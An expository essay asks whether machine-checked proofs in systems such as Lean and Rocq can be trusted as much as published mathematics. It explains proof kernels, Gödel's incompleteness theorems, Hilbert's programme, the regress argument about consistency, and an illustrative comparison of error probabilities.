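# Can Machine-Checked Proofs Be Trusted as Much as Established Mathematics? Gödel's Theorems, Consistency and the Judgement of Mathematicians

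## Formal proofs, proof checkers and Gödel's theorems

A machine-checked proof is written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. These programs are called proof assistants, and the main examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians have used them to check some famous results, including the four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres.

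A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms and rules of a particular theory, but not that the theory is consistent, meaning free of contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind that can handle basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Some conclude that machine checking only moves the doubt from the proof to the theory behind it. Others reply that published mathematics also assumes a consistent theory and is checked less strictly. Still others hold that trust in mathematics comes from the people who read a proof and build on it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a checker does and what Gödel's theorem rules out.

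### Formal systems

A formal system, or theory, consists of a precise language, axioms in that language, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must also be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A program can therefore decide whether a given text is a proof, but for theories of even modest strength, no program can decide in every case whether a given statement has a proof.

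Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is a good example. It has axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. Induction gives a separate axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise any of them by its form. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is much stronger. It suffices for all ordinary mathematics and is the usual reference foundation.

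Journal proofs, by contrast, are informal arguments for human readers, and they leave out steps those readers can supply. Phrases such as "by symmetry", "a standard compactness argument" and "the other case is similar" stand for steps the author has not written out. Most mathematicians assume that a correct informal proof could be expanded into a formal one in ZFC, but they almost never do so, because the result would be very long and the work would teach them little. Proof assistants make the expansion feasible by letting software fill in most of the small steps.

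### A small proof in Lean

Here is a complete Lean proof of the trivial fact that if *a* holds and *b* holds, then "*b* and *a*" holds. It is shortened from an example in the chapter *Tactics* of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official textbook.

```
theorem both (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces two propositions, *a* and *b*, and two assumptions, `ha`, a proof of *a*, and `hb`, a proof of *b*. The claim comes after the colon, with ∧ for "and". The three lines below are tactics, or instructions for building a proof. `apply And.intro` applies the rule that a proof of each half gives a proof of the whole, which leaves two goals, *b* and then *a*. `exact hb` closes the first and `exact ha` closes the second.

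A user normally stops there. Lean, though, has turned the instructions into a separate object, a proof term:

```
fun a b ha hb => And.intro hb ha
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a proof of "*b* and *a*". Lean's foundation is a type theory, in which every object has a type, as 7 has the type "natural number". A proposition is itself a type whose objects are its proofs, so `t : p` means "t is a proof of p", as the chapter *Propositions and Proofs* of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type.

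The kernel performs that check. It is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, and users have to trust it. Here it works out the type of the term, starting with the innermost parts. `hb` has type *b* and `ha` has type *a*, so `And.intro hb ha` has type *b* ∧ *a*. The whole function therefore has the type "for all propositions *a* and *b*, if *a*, then if *b*, then *b* ∧ *a*". The kernel compares this with the statement the user wrote and, since they match, admits the theorem. If a faulty tactic had produced `And.intro ha hb` instead, the types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected the term.

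A good deal of other software processes the user's text before it reaches the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean first parses the text, then "elaborates" it (translates the convenient language people write into a much plainer core language), and only then passes the result to the kernel. The complicated code is in the elaborator, which users can extend freely. None of this software has to be correct for the theorem to be correct. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, describes tactics as untrusted code that only produces terms to be checked elsewhere. The Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same separation. Isabelle and HOL Light achieve a similar effect by letting only a small core of the program create theorems, one rule at a time.

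### What one contradiction does

A theory is consistent if there is no statement *A* for which it proves both *A* and not-*A*. In ordinary logic, a theory that proves both also proves every other statement *B*, so even a contradiction about some exotic set would affect the whole theory.

1. *A* holds, so "*A* or *B*" holds.
2. Not-*A* holds, so of the two alternatives only *B* is left.
3. Therefore *B*.

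The argument works whatever *B* is. Some logical systems block one of its steps, but ZFC and the four proof assistants named above do not. Lean builds the principle into its definitions. The proposition `False` should have no proofs, "not *p*" means that a proof of *p* would yield a proof of `False`, and a rule called `False.elim` turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* illustrates this by adding an axiom that supplies a proof of `False` and deriving 1 = 0 from it in a single line. The kernel correctly accepts the derivation, because the rules permit it.

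If the theory behind Lean were inconsistent, every statement in Lean would have a proof that even a bug-free kernel would accept, and so would its negation.

### The two incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic. Both have conditions, and popular accounts tend to drop them.

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system *T* that contains Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with seven axioms and no induction. It states that some sentence in the language of *T* can be neither proved nor refuted in *T*. Gödel's version assumed a little more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

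By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system *T* that contains somewhat more arithmetic does not prove Con(*T*), the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of *T*. For the standard proof, it is enough that *T* contains primitive recursive arithmetic, which has a restricted form of induction.

Gödel's theorems do not hold without their conditions. The theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is too weak for the theorems to apply, and it is complete, meaning that every sentence in its language can be proved or disproved. Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is also complete, but the whole numbers cannot be defined in it. Taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would also give a complete theory, but not a formal system, because no program could recognise its axioms.

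The second theorem also shows less than it may seem to. It rules out a proof of Con(*T*) in *T*, but other theories can prove Con(*T*), if only by taking it as an axiom. The theorem also leaves open whether there are good grounds for believing Con(*T*).

### Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency

The proof starts by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol of the language gets a number, so a string of symbols becomes a sequence of numbers. A sequence can be packed into a single number, for instance by using its entries as exponents of successive primes. The sequence 3, 1, 4 then becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factoring 15,000 recovers the sequence. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too. The number of the formula *A* is written ⌜*A*⌝.

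Since a program can check proofs, "*x* is the number of a proof of the formula with number *y*" is a relation between numbers that one can settle by calculation. Even weak arithmetic can express it and get every particular case right. Call the formula Prf(*x*, *y*), and let Prov(*y*) abbreviate "there is an *x* such that Prf(*x*, *y*)". Now the consistency of *T* has an arithmetical translation:

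Con(*T*): not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)

Con(*T*) is the statement that no number encodes a proof in *T* of 0 = 1. This is enough to express consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1. Con(*T*) is a universal arithmetical (Π₁) statement, meaning a claim that every natural number passes a test that a computer can carry out, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Gödel then constructed a sentence *G* for which *T* proves this equivalence:

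*G* if and only if not Prov(⌜*G*⌝)

People often describe *G* as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking this too literally, since *T* proves only that *G* has the same truth value as the sentence expressing that *G* is unprovable in *T*, and the argument needs nothing more.

Suppose *T* proves *G*. Then there is an actual proof, with an actual number *n*, and *T* can confirm by calculation that *n* encodes a proof of *G*. So *T* proves Prov(⌜*G*⌝). But from *G* and the equivalence, *T* also proves not-Prov(⌜*G*⌝), and *T* is inconsistent. Hence, if *T* is consistent, *T* does not prove *G*. (It also follows that *G* is true, since what *G* amounts to is that it has no proof in *T*.)

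The second theorem comes from noticing that the paragraph above is itself a piece of elementary reasoning about finite strings, and therefore about numbers. *T* contains enough arithmetic to reproduce it. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, describes the proof as essentially this act of formalising the argument inside *T*. The conclusion of the paragraph was "if *T* is consistent, *G* has no proof in *T*", and its formal counterpart, which *T* proves, is:

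Con(*T*) implies not Prov(⌜*G*⌝)

The right-hand side is equivalent to *G*, so *T* proves that Con(*T*) implies *G*. If *T* also proved Con(*T*), it would prove *G*, and we have just seen that *T* is inconsistent if it proves *G*. So a consistent *T* does not prove Con(*T*).

Most of the labour lies in the claim that *T* can reproduce the argument. The usual way to organise it goes back to Martin Löb, who in 1955 isolated three properties of Prov that suffice:

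- If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves Prov(⌜*A*⌝).
- *T* proves that if Prov(⌜*A* implies *B*⌝) and Prov(⌜*A*⌝), then Prov(⌜*B*⌝).
- *T* proves that if Prov(⌜*A*⌝), then Prov(⌜Prov(⌜*A*⌝)⌝).

These properties allow the following argument inside *T*. Assume Prov(⌜*G*⌝). The third property gives Prov(⌜Prov(⌜*G*⌝)⌝). The other two, applied to the equivalence that defines *G*, give Prov(⌜not Prov(⌜*G*⌝)⌝). So Prov(⌜*G*⌝) and its negation both have proofs, and therefore so does 0 = 1. The contrapositive is that Con(*T*) implies not-Prov(⌜*G*⌝).

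The theorem depends on expressing provability in the natural way. Rosser's 1936 argument used a modified definition, under which a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller number. For a consistent theory this gives exactly the same theorems, yet *T* can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. Few people find this reassuring, because the modified definition makes the result almost automatic and doesn't help someone who doubts that *T* is consistent in the ordinary sense.

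### Which theories fall under the theorems

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, ZFC and every consistent extension of either whose axioms a program can recognise. Adding Con(*T*), the statement that *T* is consistent, to such a theory *T* as a new axiom does not avoid the theorem, because the enlarged theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either. The theorem also covers theories in other languages, provided arithmetic can be translated into them, as it can into set theory.

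Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to Lean's theory for the same reason. Lean's natural numbers come with addition, multiplication and full induction, and the argument does not depend on whether the logic is classical. The Lean Language Reference lists consistency among the theory's features, meaning that no term of type `False` can be built without axioms. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The same is true of the theory with the three standard axioms that most mathematics in Lean uses.

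Lean does not strictly meet the textbook definition of a formal system, because its checker does not always finish with a yes or no. Its developers acknowledge that someone can deliberately write a term that makes the checker run forever. Gödel's argument still applies, because it requires only that a program could list all the theorems given unlimited time.

### What Hilbert wanted

The second theorem was a blow to a plan that David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, had put forward in the early 1920s. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl had attacked classical mathematics for treating infinite collections as finished objects. Hilbert wanted to keep the infinite and answer them using only reasoning they would accept. He argued that nobody could doubt "finitary" reasoning about concrete signs, such as seeing that the strokes 11 followed by 111 give the same row as 111 followed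 by 11. Classical mathematics deals with infinite sets, but its proofs, once formalised, are finite rows of signs. He therefore planned to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then show, by finitary reasoning about those rows, that none of them is a derivation of a contradiction. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, describes Hilbert's method, which was to transform formal proofs step by step until they no longer appealed to the infinite.

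By 1928 Hilbert believed that his collaborators had done this for number theory and had nearly done it for analysis. In September 1930 Gödel announced the first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. John von Neumann, who was in the audience and had worked on Hilbert's programme, soon derived the second theorem as a corollary and wrote to Gödel, who had already found it.

The second theorem blocks the programme in its original form. A proof of Con(*T*) inside *T* would be weak evidence, since an inconsistent theory also proves Con(*T*). Hilbert hoped instead for a proof by much weaker means than *T* itself, so that the safe part of mathematics could be used to justify the risky part. But if the weaker means can be formalised within *T*, a proof that uses them is also a proof in *T*, which the theorem rules out if *T* is consistent. The programme could therefore succeed only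 with finitary reasoning that could not be formalised in *T*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Gödel left that possibility open in 1931, and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, also regarded the matter as unsettled. Since about 1934, however, almost everyone has accepted that the methods Hilbert's school counted as finitary can all be formalised in Peano arithmetic. Later consistency proofs, such as Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof for Peano arithmetic, need some principle from outside the theory in question.

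### Three questions inside "the proof is verified"

Someone who hears that a computer has verified a proof may think this shows three separate things: that the theory is consistent, that the program applies the theory's rules correctly, and that the formal statement means what people think it means. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

Gödel's theorem is relevant only to whether the theory is consistent. Better engineering cannot make a theory consistent, since even a flawless kernel would accept a proof of 1 = 0 if the theory were inconsistent. Consistency is also a fairly weak requirement, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

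A soundness bug is a programming mistake that lets a checker accept something its theory does not prove. Such a bug is a fault in the software and does not affect the theory itself. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, call Coq's theory very stable and reliable, but they count on average one critical bug a year in the program that implements it. Unlike doubts about consistency, soundness bugs have ordinary remedies. Developers can fix them, and different people can write separate kernels for the same theory and compare the results. Lean, for example, has an official kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself.

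No kernel can check what a theorem's statement means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and states explicitly that Lean can answer only the first question. This hardly matters in the small example above, because anyone who knows the notation can read the first line and see what it claims. It matters more in serious mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on writing the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function is zero, as a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's large human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems. That statement is short, but it relies on a definition of the zeta function, which relies on definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and much else. The kernel can confirm that each of these definitions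 is well formed, but somebody has to read them to know that together they describe the function Riemann wrote about.

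## The argument that a checked proof only moves the doubt to another system

A sceptic who accepts that a checked proof is valid can still ask why anyone should trust the system behind it. If the answer is another proof, the sceptic can ask the same question about whatever system that proof uses. Spelled out in full, the argument is:

1. When a checker accepts a proof, it shows that the theorem follows from the axioms and rules of some system *S*.
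2. If *S* is inconsistent, every statement follows from *S*, so the proof gives no reason to believe the theorem.
3. The proof therefore supports the theorem only for people who have some reason to believe that *S* is consistent.
4. If *S* is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem.
5. A different system *S′* may prove that *S* is consistent, but *S′* must assume something that *S* cannot prove, and its proof is worthless if *S′* is inconsistent.
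6. The same holds for any system that proves *S′* consistent, and so on.
7. So no chain of checked proofs ends in certainty.

The lecture notes *Gödel for Goldilocks* (2014) state the regress in one line: only a different system can establish the consistency of the first, but then what establishes the consistency of the different one? The conclusion concerns only certainty, and does not imply that any system in use is inconsistent or that any checked theorem is false.

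### What a check establishes

Checking a proof establishes that the theorem is derivable in the checker's system. People sometimes mistakenly say that it shows the theorem to be "consistent relative to" that system. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on verified software, describes checking as giving a very strong guarantee that a formally stated claim has a formal proof from the axioms and rules of the foundation. A consistency result is a separate theorem, which someone has to state and prove.

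In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on the grounds that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. None of these grounds concerns the consistency of Lean's theory, which no amount of checking could have established.

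*HOL in HOL* (2026) contains proofs, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that higher-order logic, the kind of logic Isabelle/HOL itself uses, is consistent. Without an axiom of infinity, the logic contains no arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem does not apply and plain Isabelle/HOL is enough for the proof. With the axiom, the proof needs the extra assumption that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists.

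The sceptic can accept this correction and keep the whole argument. The sceptic's objection is that checking a proof leaves open whether the system is consistent, and that the theorems about consistency need assumptions of their own.

### Why another system does not settle the matter

Gödel's theorem matters less to the argument than one might expect, because even if *S* could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone who doubted *S*. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, makes this point about ZFC.

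For the same reason, an objection to the premise about Gödel does not help much. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Gödel's theorem concerns one particular formula, which is not equivalent, within Peano arithmetic, to what Hilbert originally meant by consistency. It offers a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent in Hilbert's sense, which Peano arithmetic can itself formalise. On this view, the slogan "no system can prove its own consistency" is too sweeping. But someone who doubts Peano arithmetic has no more reason to accept this proof than any other proof in Peano arithmetic.

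Gödel's theorem rules out proving *S* consistent in a weaker system, as Hilbert wanted to do. The proof has to use a logic that goes beyond *S* in at least some respects, as *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) notes in discussing the self-verification of HOL Light.

Believing that such a logic is consistent always takes at least as much trust as believing that *S* is. Suppose *S′* proves that *S* is consistent, but *S* is in fact inconsistent. Then some derivation in *S* ends in 0 = 1. Any system with basic arithmetic can confirm this by calculation, so *S′* also proves that *S* is inconsistent, which makes *S′* inconsistent too. Therefore, if *S′* is consistent, so is *S*, and anyone who believes the first is committed to the second. They might still find *S′* easier to believe, perhaps because its principles are easier to grasp, but that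 would be a judgement rather than something proved.

Two consistent systems cannot prove each other consistent. Suppose *A* proves that *B* is consistent and *B* proves that *A* is. *A* can verify that *B* has such a proof and can carry out the reasoning in the previous paragraph, so *A* proves that if *B* is consistent, so is *A*. Since *A* also proves that *B* is consistent, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem *A* is inconsistent.

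Two systems can, however, have relative consistency proofs in both directions, which show that if either is consistent, so is the other. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) looks forward to a network of results linking the main proof assistants, so that an error in one would mean that all of them fail. Such a failure would be much harder to overlook, but it would still be possible.

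### Doubts about the theory

Rodriguez Caballero (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, objected to an attitude he had met several times that year. People told him that their community assumed its proof assistant was consistent and counted whatever it verified as true, and "if you don't believe in that, goodbye". As a number theorist, he was happy to use proof assistants for traditional mathematics, but he doubted that all of them were suitable for studying its foundations, because "they required their own foundation". He was almost convinced by Metamath, a checker that lets the user choose the axioms, but not by Coq.

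Rodriguez Caballero's example was Russell O'Connor's Coq proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He worried that Coq could be inconsistent while Q0, a small logic designed by Peter Andrews, was consistent, though he had no objection to O'Connor's argument. When Timothy Chow, another participant, asked him to separate doubts about axioms from doubts about software, Rodriguez Caballero agreed that he had been treating Coq as identical with its theory, the calculus of inductive constructions (CIC). He then proposed that a system is a good foundation only if its own foundations are "strictly less doubtful than the foundations of traditional mathematics".

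The logician Avron (2018) restated the worry on his behalf as one about the mathematical reliability, and even the consistency, of the very complicated type system behind Coq. Anyone with that worry would not fully trust a Coq proof even if they were sure the software was correct.

The complaint finally became a comparison when Rodriguez Caballero wrote "I trust Q0 more than CIC", which he preferred to saying that he trusted any system outright. Franck Slama asked how anyone could rank two systems with different axioms and languages. Rodriguez Caballero replied that mathematicians should formalise in simple type theory first and use CIC only as a last resort. He justified this by saying that Q0 has greater "consistency strength", which reverses the usual meaning of the term, but his preference makes sense. A contradiction in Q0 would produce one in CIC, whereas nobody knows how to turn a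 contradiction in CIC into one in Q0. So Q0 is the safer choice for any theorem it can prove.

Carneiro (2018), who works on proof assistants, replied that a Coq proof also helps someone who trusts only Q0. Coq can report which axioms a proof uses, and checking that a theorem is derivable in Q0 takes less work starting from a formal Coq proof than from a journal article. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the worry about Coq in particular. It does not end the regress, because Q0 with an axiom of infinity cannot prove its own consistency either. Rodriguez Caballero did not claim to have found anything wrong with Coq.

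### Doubts about the program

Other critics apply the regress to the checker, whether human or machine. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2016) starts from the fact that every checker can make mistakes. A second checker can look for the errors of the first, and a third for those of the second, but eventually there are no checkers left. Self-verification does not help, since a faulty program could wrongly report that it is correct. The last checker is usually a human being, whose reasoning nobody can verify. According to Yampolskiy, more checking makes an error less probable but never impossible. He applies this to human referees as well, and to his own paper, which he describes as probably correct.

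In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a similar argument about the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, 162 of which Lean had verified. They argue that a mathematician who accepts those 162 must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on why inspecting a program's source code is not enough, because the tools that compile and run it could be faulty.

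DeMillo and Lipton's list of what must be trusted is too long. Nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel checks the finished proof whatever its origin. The translation matters only for the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which people can read. That leaves the kernel, the compiler and the hardware. DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "house of cards" resting on an inconsistent foundation, but they describe a bug that lets a false statement into a shared library, which could happen even if the underlying theory were consistent.

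Independent checkers are the usual remedy for bugs, although DeMillo and Lipton report that in 2026 one such checker missed errors that the Lean kernel had also missed. In *Riemann con leche*, an account of that year's kernel bugs, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) describes a collection of 36 checkers and a new one with a formal proof of its own correctness. These are good answers to Yampolskiy, but they would not reassure Avron's sceptic, because agreement between even a hundred checkers shows nothing about whether the theory is consistent. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes the same distinction, noting that Gödel's theorems have no bearing on the task of showing that a program correctly implements its logic.

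*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of peer review, accepts that Gödel's theorems still apply to Lean, but argues that trust is now better placed because it has moved from one person's judgement of another to "a small, public, repeatable procedure". That is a good reason to worry less about human error, but it does not reduce the doubt about the theory.

### Doubts about objective truth

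In *Accepted Proofs*, the number theorist Granville (2023) compares mathematicians' response to Gödel's theorems to that of people in the penthouse of a tall tower who learn of a small fire below and, once the smoke clears, carry on as before. Some eminent mathematicians have suggested that a good enough computer program could get round the problem, but Granville answers that all general-purpose computing systems can compute the same things, so none has a theoretical advantage. He also asks who the "independent authority" behind a formal proof would be, and whether a program that can only be checked by its own logic might keep repeating a subtle error.

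Granville thinks mathematicians can safely ignore implementation errors if two sufficiently independent systems agree, and he suggests that programs could referee one another's output. But he rejects the idea that this would produce objective truth. Mathematicians accepted Leibniz's and Newton's infinitesimals in the seventeenth century and later replaced them with the arguments of Cauchy and Weierstrass, and Granville sees no guarantee that today's framework will last either. On his view, even a flawless check in a consistent system would show only that a result is correct by current standards.

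This claim goes further than the regress argument, and the example only partly supports it, because most theorems stayed the same when the justification of calculus changed.

Granville also thinks that formal proofs are fragile. Experts can usually repair a gap in an ordinary proof because they understand the plan behind it, whereas an error in a formal proof puts much more in doubt, and few people can read the details. This is a fair description of what a contradiction in the theory would do, but less so of ordinary mistakes, which the checker normally rejects before anyone relies on them.

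### Unfamiliar foundations

The sceptic can add that proof assistants often rest on theories more complicated and less familiar than set theory. ZFC describes a single relation, membership, and logicians have studied it for about a century. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* describes Lean's theory as having an infinite hierarchy of universes (types whose objects are themselves types), a general scheme for defining new types, rules for when two expressions count as equal, and additional axioms. Lean's theory also assumes more than ZFC, since it corresponds to ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

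Few users have examined any of this. According to the Lean community's *What are the foundations of this project?*, foundations are almost entirely irrelevant to mathematicians, and this remains mostly true when they use a proof assistant. The same page notes that CIC was invented for Coq. Rodriguez Caballero wrote that he was most troubled by a remark from Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who promoted proof assistants, that CIC was not cleanly defined.

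Fewer people are able to notice an inconsistency in a complex theory, although complexity does not itself cause one. A consistent theory can also prove falsehoods. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then so is this theory, but its added axiom is false. Users of an unfamiliar theory therefore need some assurance that it is consistent and that what it proves is true.

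This point applies much more to Lean and Rocq than to other systems. HOL Light uses a version of simple type theory, which is close to what Rodriguez Caballero recommended, and Metamath's main library works directly from ZFC.

### What would defeat the argument

The argument shows that nobody can prove *S* consistent without assuming something further. To conclude that nobody has a good reason to trust *S*, the sceptic must also assume that only a proof could be a good reason. One way to defeat the argument is therefore to give a reason other than a proof for trusting some system. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* observes that mathematicians accept strong systems such as set theory on little more than intuition and experience. The AskPhilosophers contributor thinks that ZFC needs no consistency proof, because nobody has a good reason to suspect that it is inconsistent.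 If these reasons are enough, the chain can stop at ZFC. They would not provide certainty, so a defender would have to argue that trust does not require it. A defender of Lean would also have to show that the same reasons apply to the stronger theory Lean uses.

The other way is to show that the doubt applies equally to whatever we compare checked proofs with. If a journal proof of the same theorem also depends on the consistency of an unproved theory, the regress gives no reason to prefer the journal proof. But if Lean's theory were more doubtful than whatever the journal proof needs, as Rodriguez Caballero suspected of Coq's, the sceptic would still have a reason to prefer the journal proof.

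## The reply that published mathematics rests on the same assumption

Someone can accept the regress argument and still see no reason to trust a checked proof less than a published one. A journal proof also shows only that its conclusion follows from certain principles, and if those principles contradict each other, it gives the conclusion no support either. Chow argues in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that accepting any theorem means accepting the assumptions behind its proof. On this view, the doubt that Gödel's theorem leaves open applies to mathematics in general and is no particular reason to distrust computers.

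### Doubting the axioms and doubting the program

Timothy Chow advised Rodriguez Caballero to keep doubts about the axioms apart from doubts about the program, and he divides responsibility the same way. Chow thinks that the people who write proof assistants are responsible only for the program, which might wrongly declare something a theorem because of a bug, a hardware fault or a cosmic ray hitting the machine. Judging whether a set of axioms is consistent is "not really the job" of the developers, because a program can check each step equally well whether or not the axioms are consistent.

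Smith (2008), the AskPhilosophers contributor who saw no need for a consistency proof of ZFC, explains why a person can be sure that a particular argument is valid but unsure whether the system it belongs to is consistent. Seeing that an argument is valid requires examining only that argument, but showing that a system is consistent requires ruling out a contradiction in every argument the system allows.

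The distinction also helps explain the "goodbye" that Rodriguez Caballero complained of. According to Chow, developers readily admit that their programs are imperfect and usually want to hear about specific problems. But if someone has only a general unease, developers can do little except recommend another proof assistant or invite that person to write one.

The distinction is clearest for a checker such as Metamath, which takes its axioms from the user. The developers of Lean and Rocq chose a theory and built it into the kernel, so anyone who doubts that theory also doubts their decision. Chow accepted part of this, writing later in Rodriguez Caballero's thread that a mathematician who doubts a system will naturally be dissatisfied with a proof assistant that is built on it. He suggested that such a person really wants a tool that can check whether a theorem follows from any axioms, in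 any logic, that the user supplies. Then even someone like Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who doubted some very weak theories of arithmetic, could test a theorem by his own standards. Chow thought that most people in the field would see the value of such a tool, but that it would be harder to build than it sounds.

### What a proof of its own consistency would be worth

A system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent system also proves its own consistency, as both the logician Torkel Franzén and the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observe. So Gödel did not take away a reassurance that mathematicians would otherwise have had, though the regress argument can make it seem that he did.

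Suppose Gödel's theorem were false, and some consistent systems did prove their own consistency. Every inconsistent system would still prove its own consistency, while a consistent one might not. Learning that a system proves its own consistency could therefore never make it more likely that the system is consistent.

Hilbert hoped to prove strong theories consistent by much weaker means. Such a proof would have been valuable, and Gödel's theorem ruled it out. But Hilbert wanted it to secure the mathematics that people were already publishing, decades before anyone built a proof assistant, so published mathematics is no better off without it than machine-checked mathematics is.

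In *Gödel on the net*, a set of web pages about misuses of the theorem, Franzén also questions the popular conclusion that nobody can know that mathematics is consistent. He points out on the page *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* that this conclusion needs an extra premise, that nobody can know an arithmetical sentence to be true unless ZFC proves it. He sees no obvious reason to accept this premise. One could equally say that people know some arithmetical truths that ZFC cannot prove, including that ZFC is consistent. He concedes that most mathematicians will most likely never regard any argument for the consistency of ZFC as definitive, because ZFC already covers all the reasoning they find unproblematic. This applies equally to journal authors and users of proof assistants.

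Vladimir Voevodsky applied Gödel's theorem more widely. In a 2010 lecture he asked his audience to take seriously the possibility that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and he found the standard proofs of its consistency unconvincing. Chow could make sense of Voevodsky's appeal to Gödel only as a rejection of every consistency proof. In Rodriguez Caballero's thread, Chow added that such a rejection would count equally against the foundations Voevodsky himself proposed. An objection that applies to every foundation gives no reason to prefer one foundation over another, or to trust a proof published in a journal more than one checked by a computer.

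### Adding up the chances of error

The comparison is easier to judge as a sum. A checked proof can mislead people if its foundation fails (the theory proves something false), if the checker errs, or if the formal statement does not mean what people think. So:

P(a checked proof misleads) ≤ P(foundation fails) + P(checker errs) + P(statement is wrong)

For a published proof, readers do the checking, and they can also misunderstand what the theorem claims:

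P(a published proof misleads) ≤ P(foundation fails) + P(readers miss an error) + P(statement is misread)

The sign is "at most" because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

Here is an example with invented numbers. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of anything.

| Chances in 100,000 (illustrative) | Checked proof | Published proof |
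|---|---|---|
| Foundation fails | 10 | 10 |
| Checker errs, or readers miss an error | 1 | 1,000 |
| Statement is wrong, or misread | 100 | 100 |
| Total (upper limit) | 111 | 1,110 |

The published proof's limit is higher by 999, all of it from the middle row. If someone far more worried about the foundation puts its chance of failure at 5,000 in 100,000, or 5%, the totals become 5,101 and 6,100, and the difference is still 999. Doubt about the foundation raises both totals equally, so it favours neither side. It does make the choice matter less, because the published total is now only about 1.2 times the checked total, down from ten times. Someone who seriously doubts the foundation therefore has little to gain from checking, but still no reason to avoid it.

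Comparing upper limits is slightly different from comparing the chances themselves, but the same conclusion follows from an exact formula:

P(at least one failure) = P(foundation fails) + P(foundation holds) × P(another failure, given that the foundation holds)

If both proofs rest on the same foundation, the risk that it fails is the same for both. So unless the foundation is certain to fail, the safer proof is the one less likely to go wrong in some other way.

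None of this guarantees that the checked proof is safer. If the formal statement were wrong 2,000 times in 100,000, the checked total in the table would be 2,011, well above the published total. We need evidence to know how often each kind of error happens. A theorem can also have both kinds of proof, which would make the number in the middle row smaller still, because the checker and the readers would both have to fail.

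### Whether the foundation is really shared

The sceptic's best reply is that the first row is not the same for both. Lean's theory assumes more than ZFC does, and many published theorems need much less than ZFC. A stronger theory proves everything that a weaker theory contained in it proves, including anything false, so it is at least as likely to fail. The checked proof then carries an extra risk that the stronger theory fails while the weaker one holds. In the example, this risk would have to exceed 999 in 100,000, or about 1%, to outweigh the advantage of checking.

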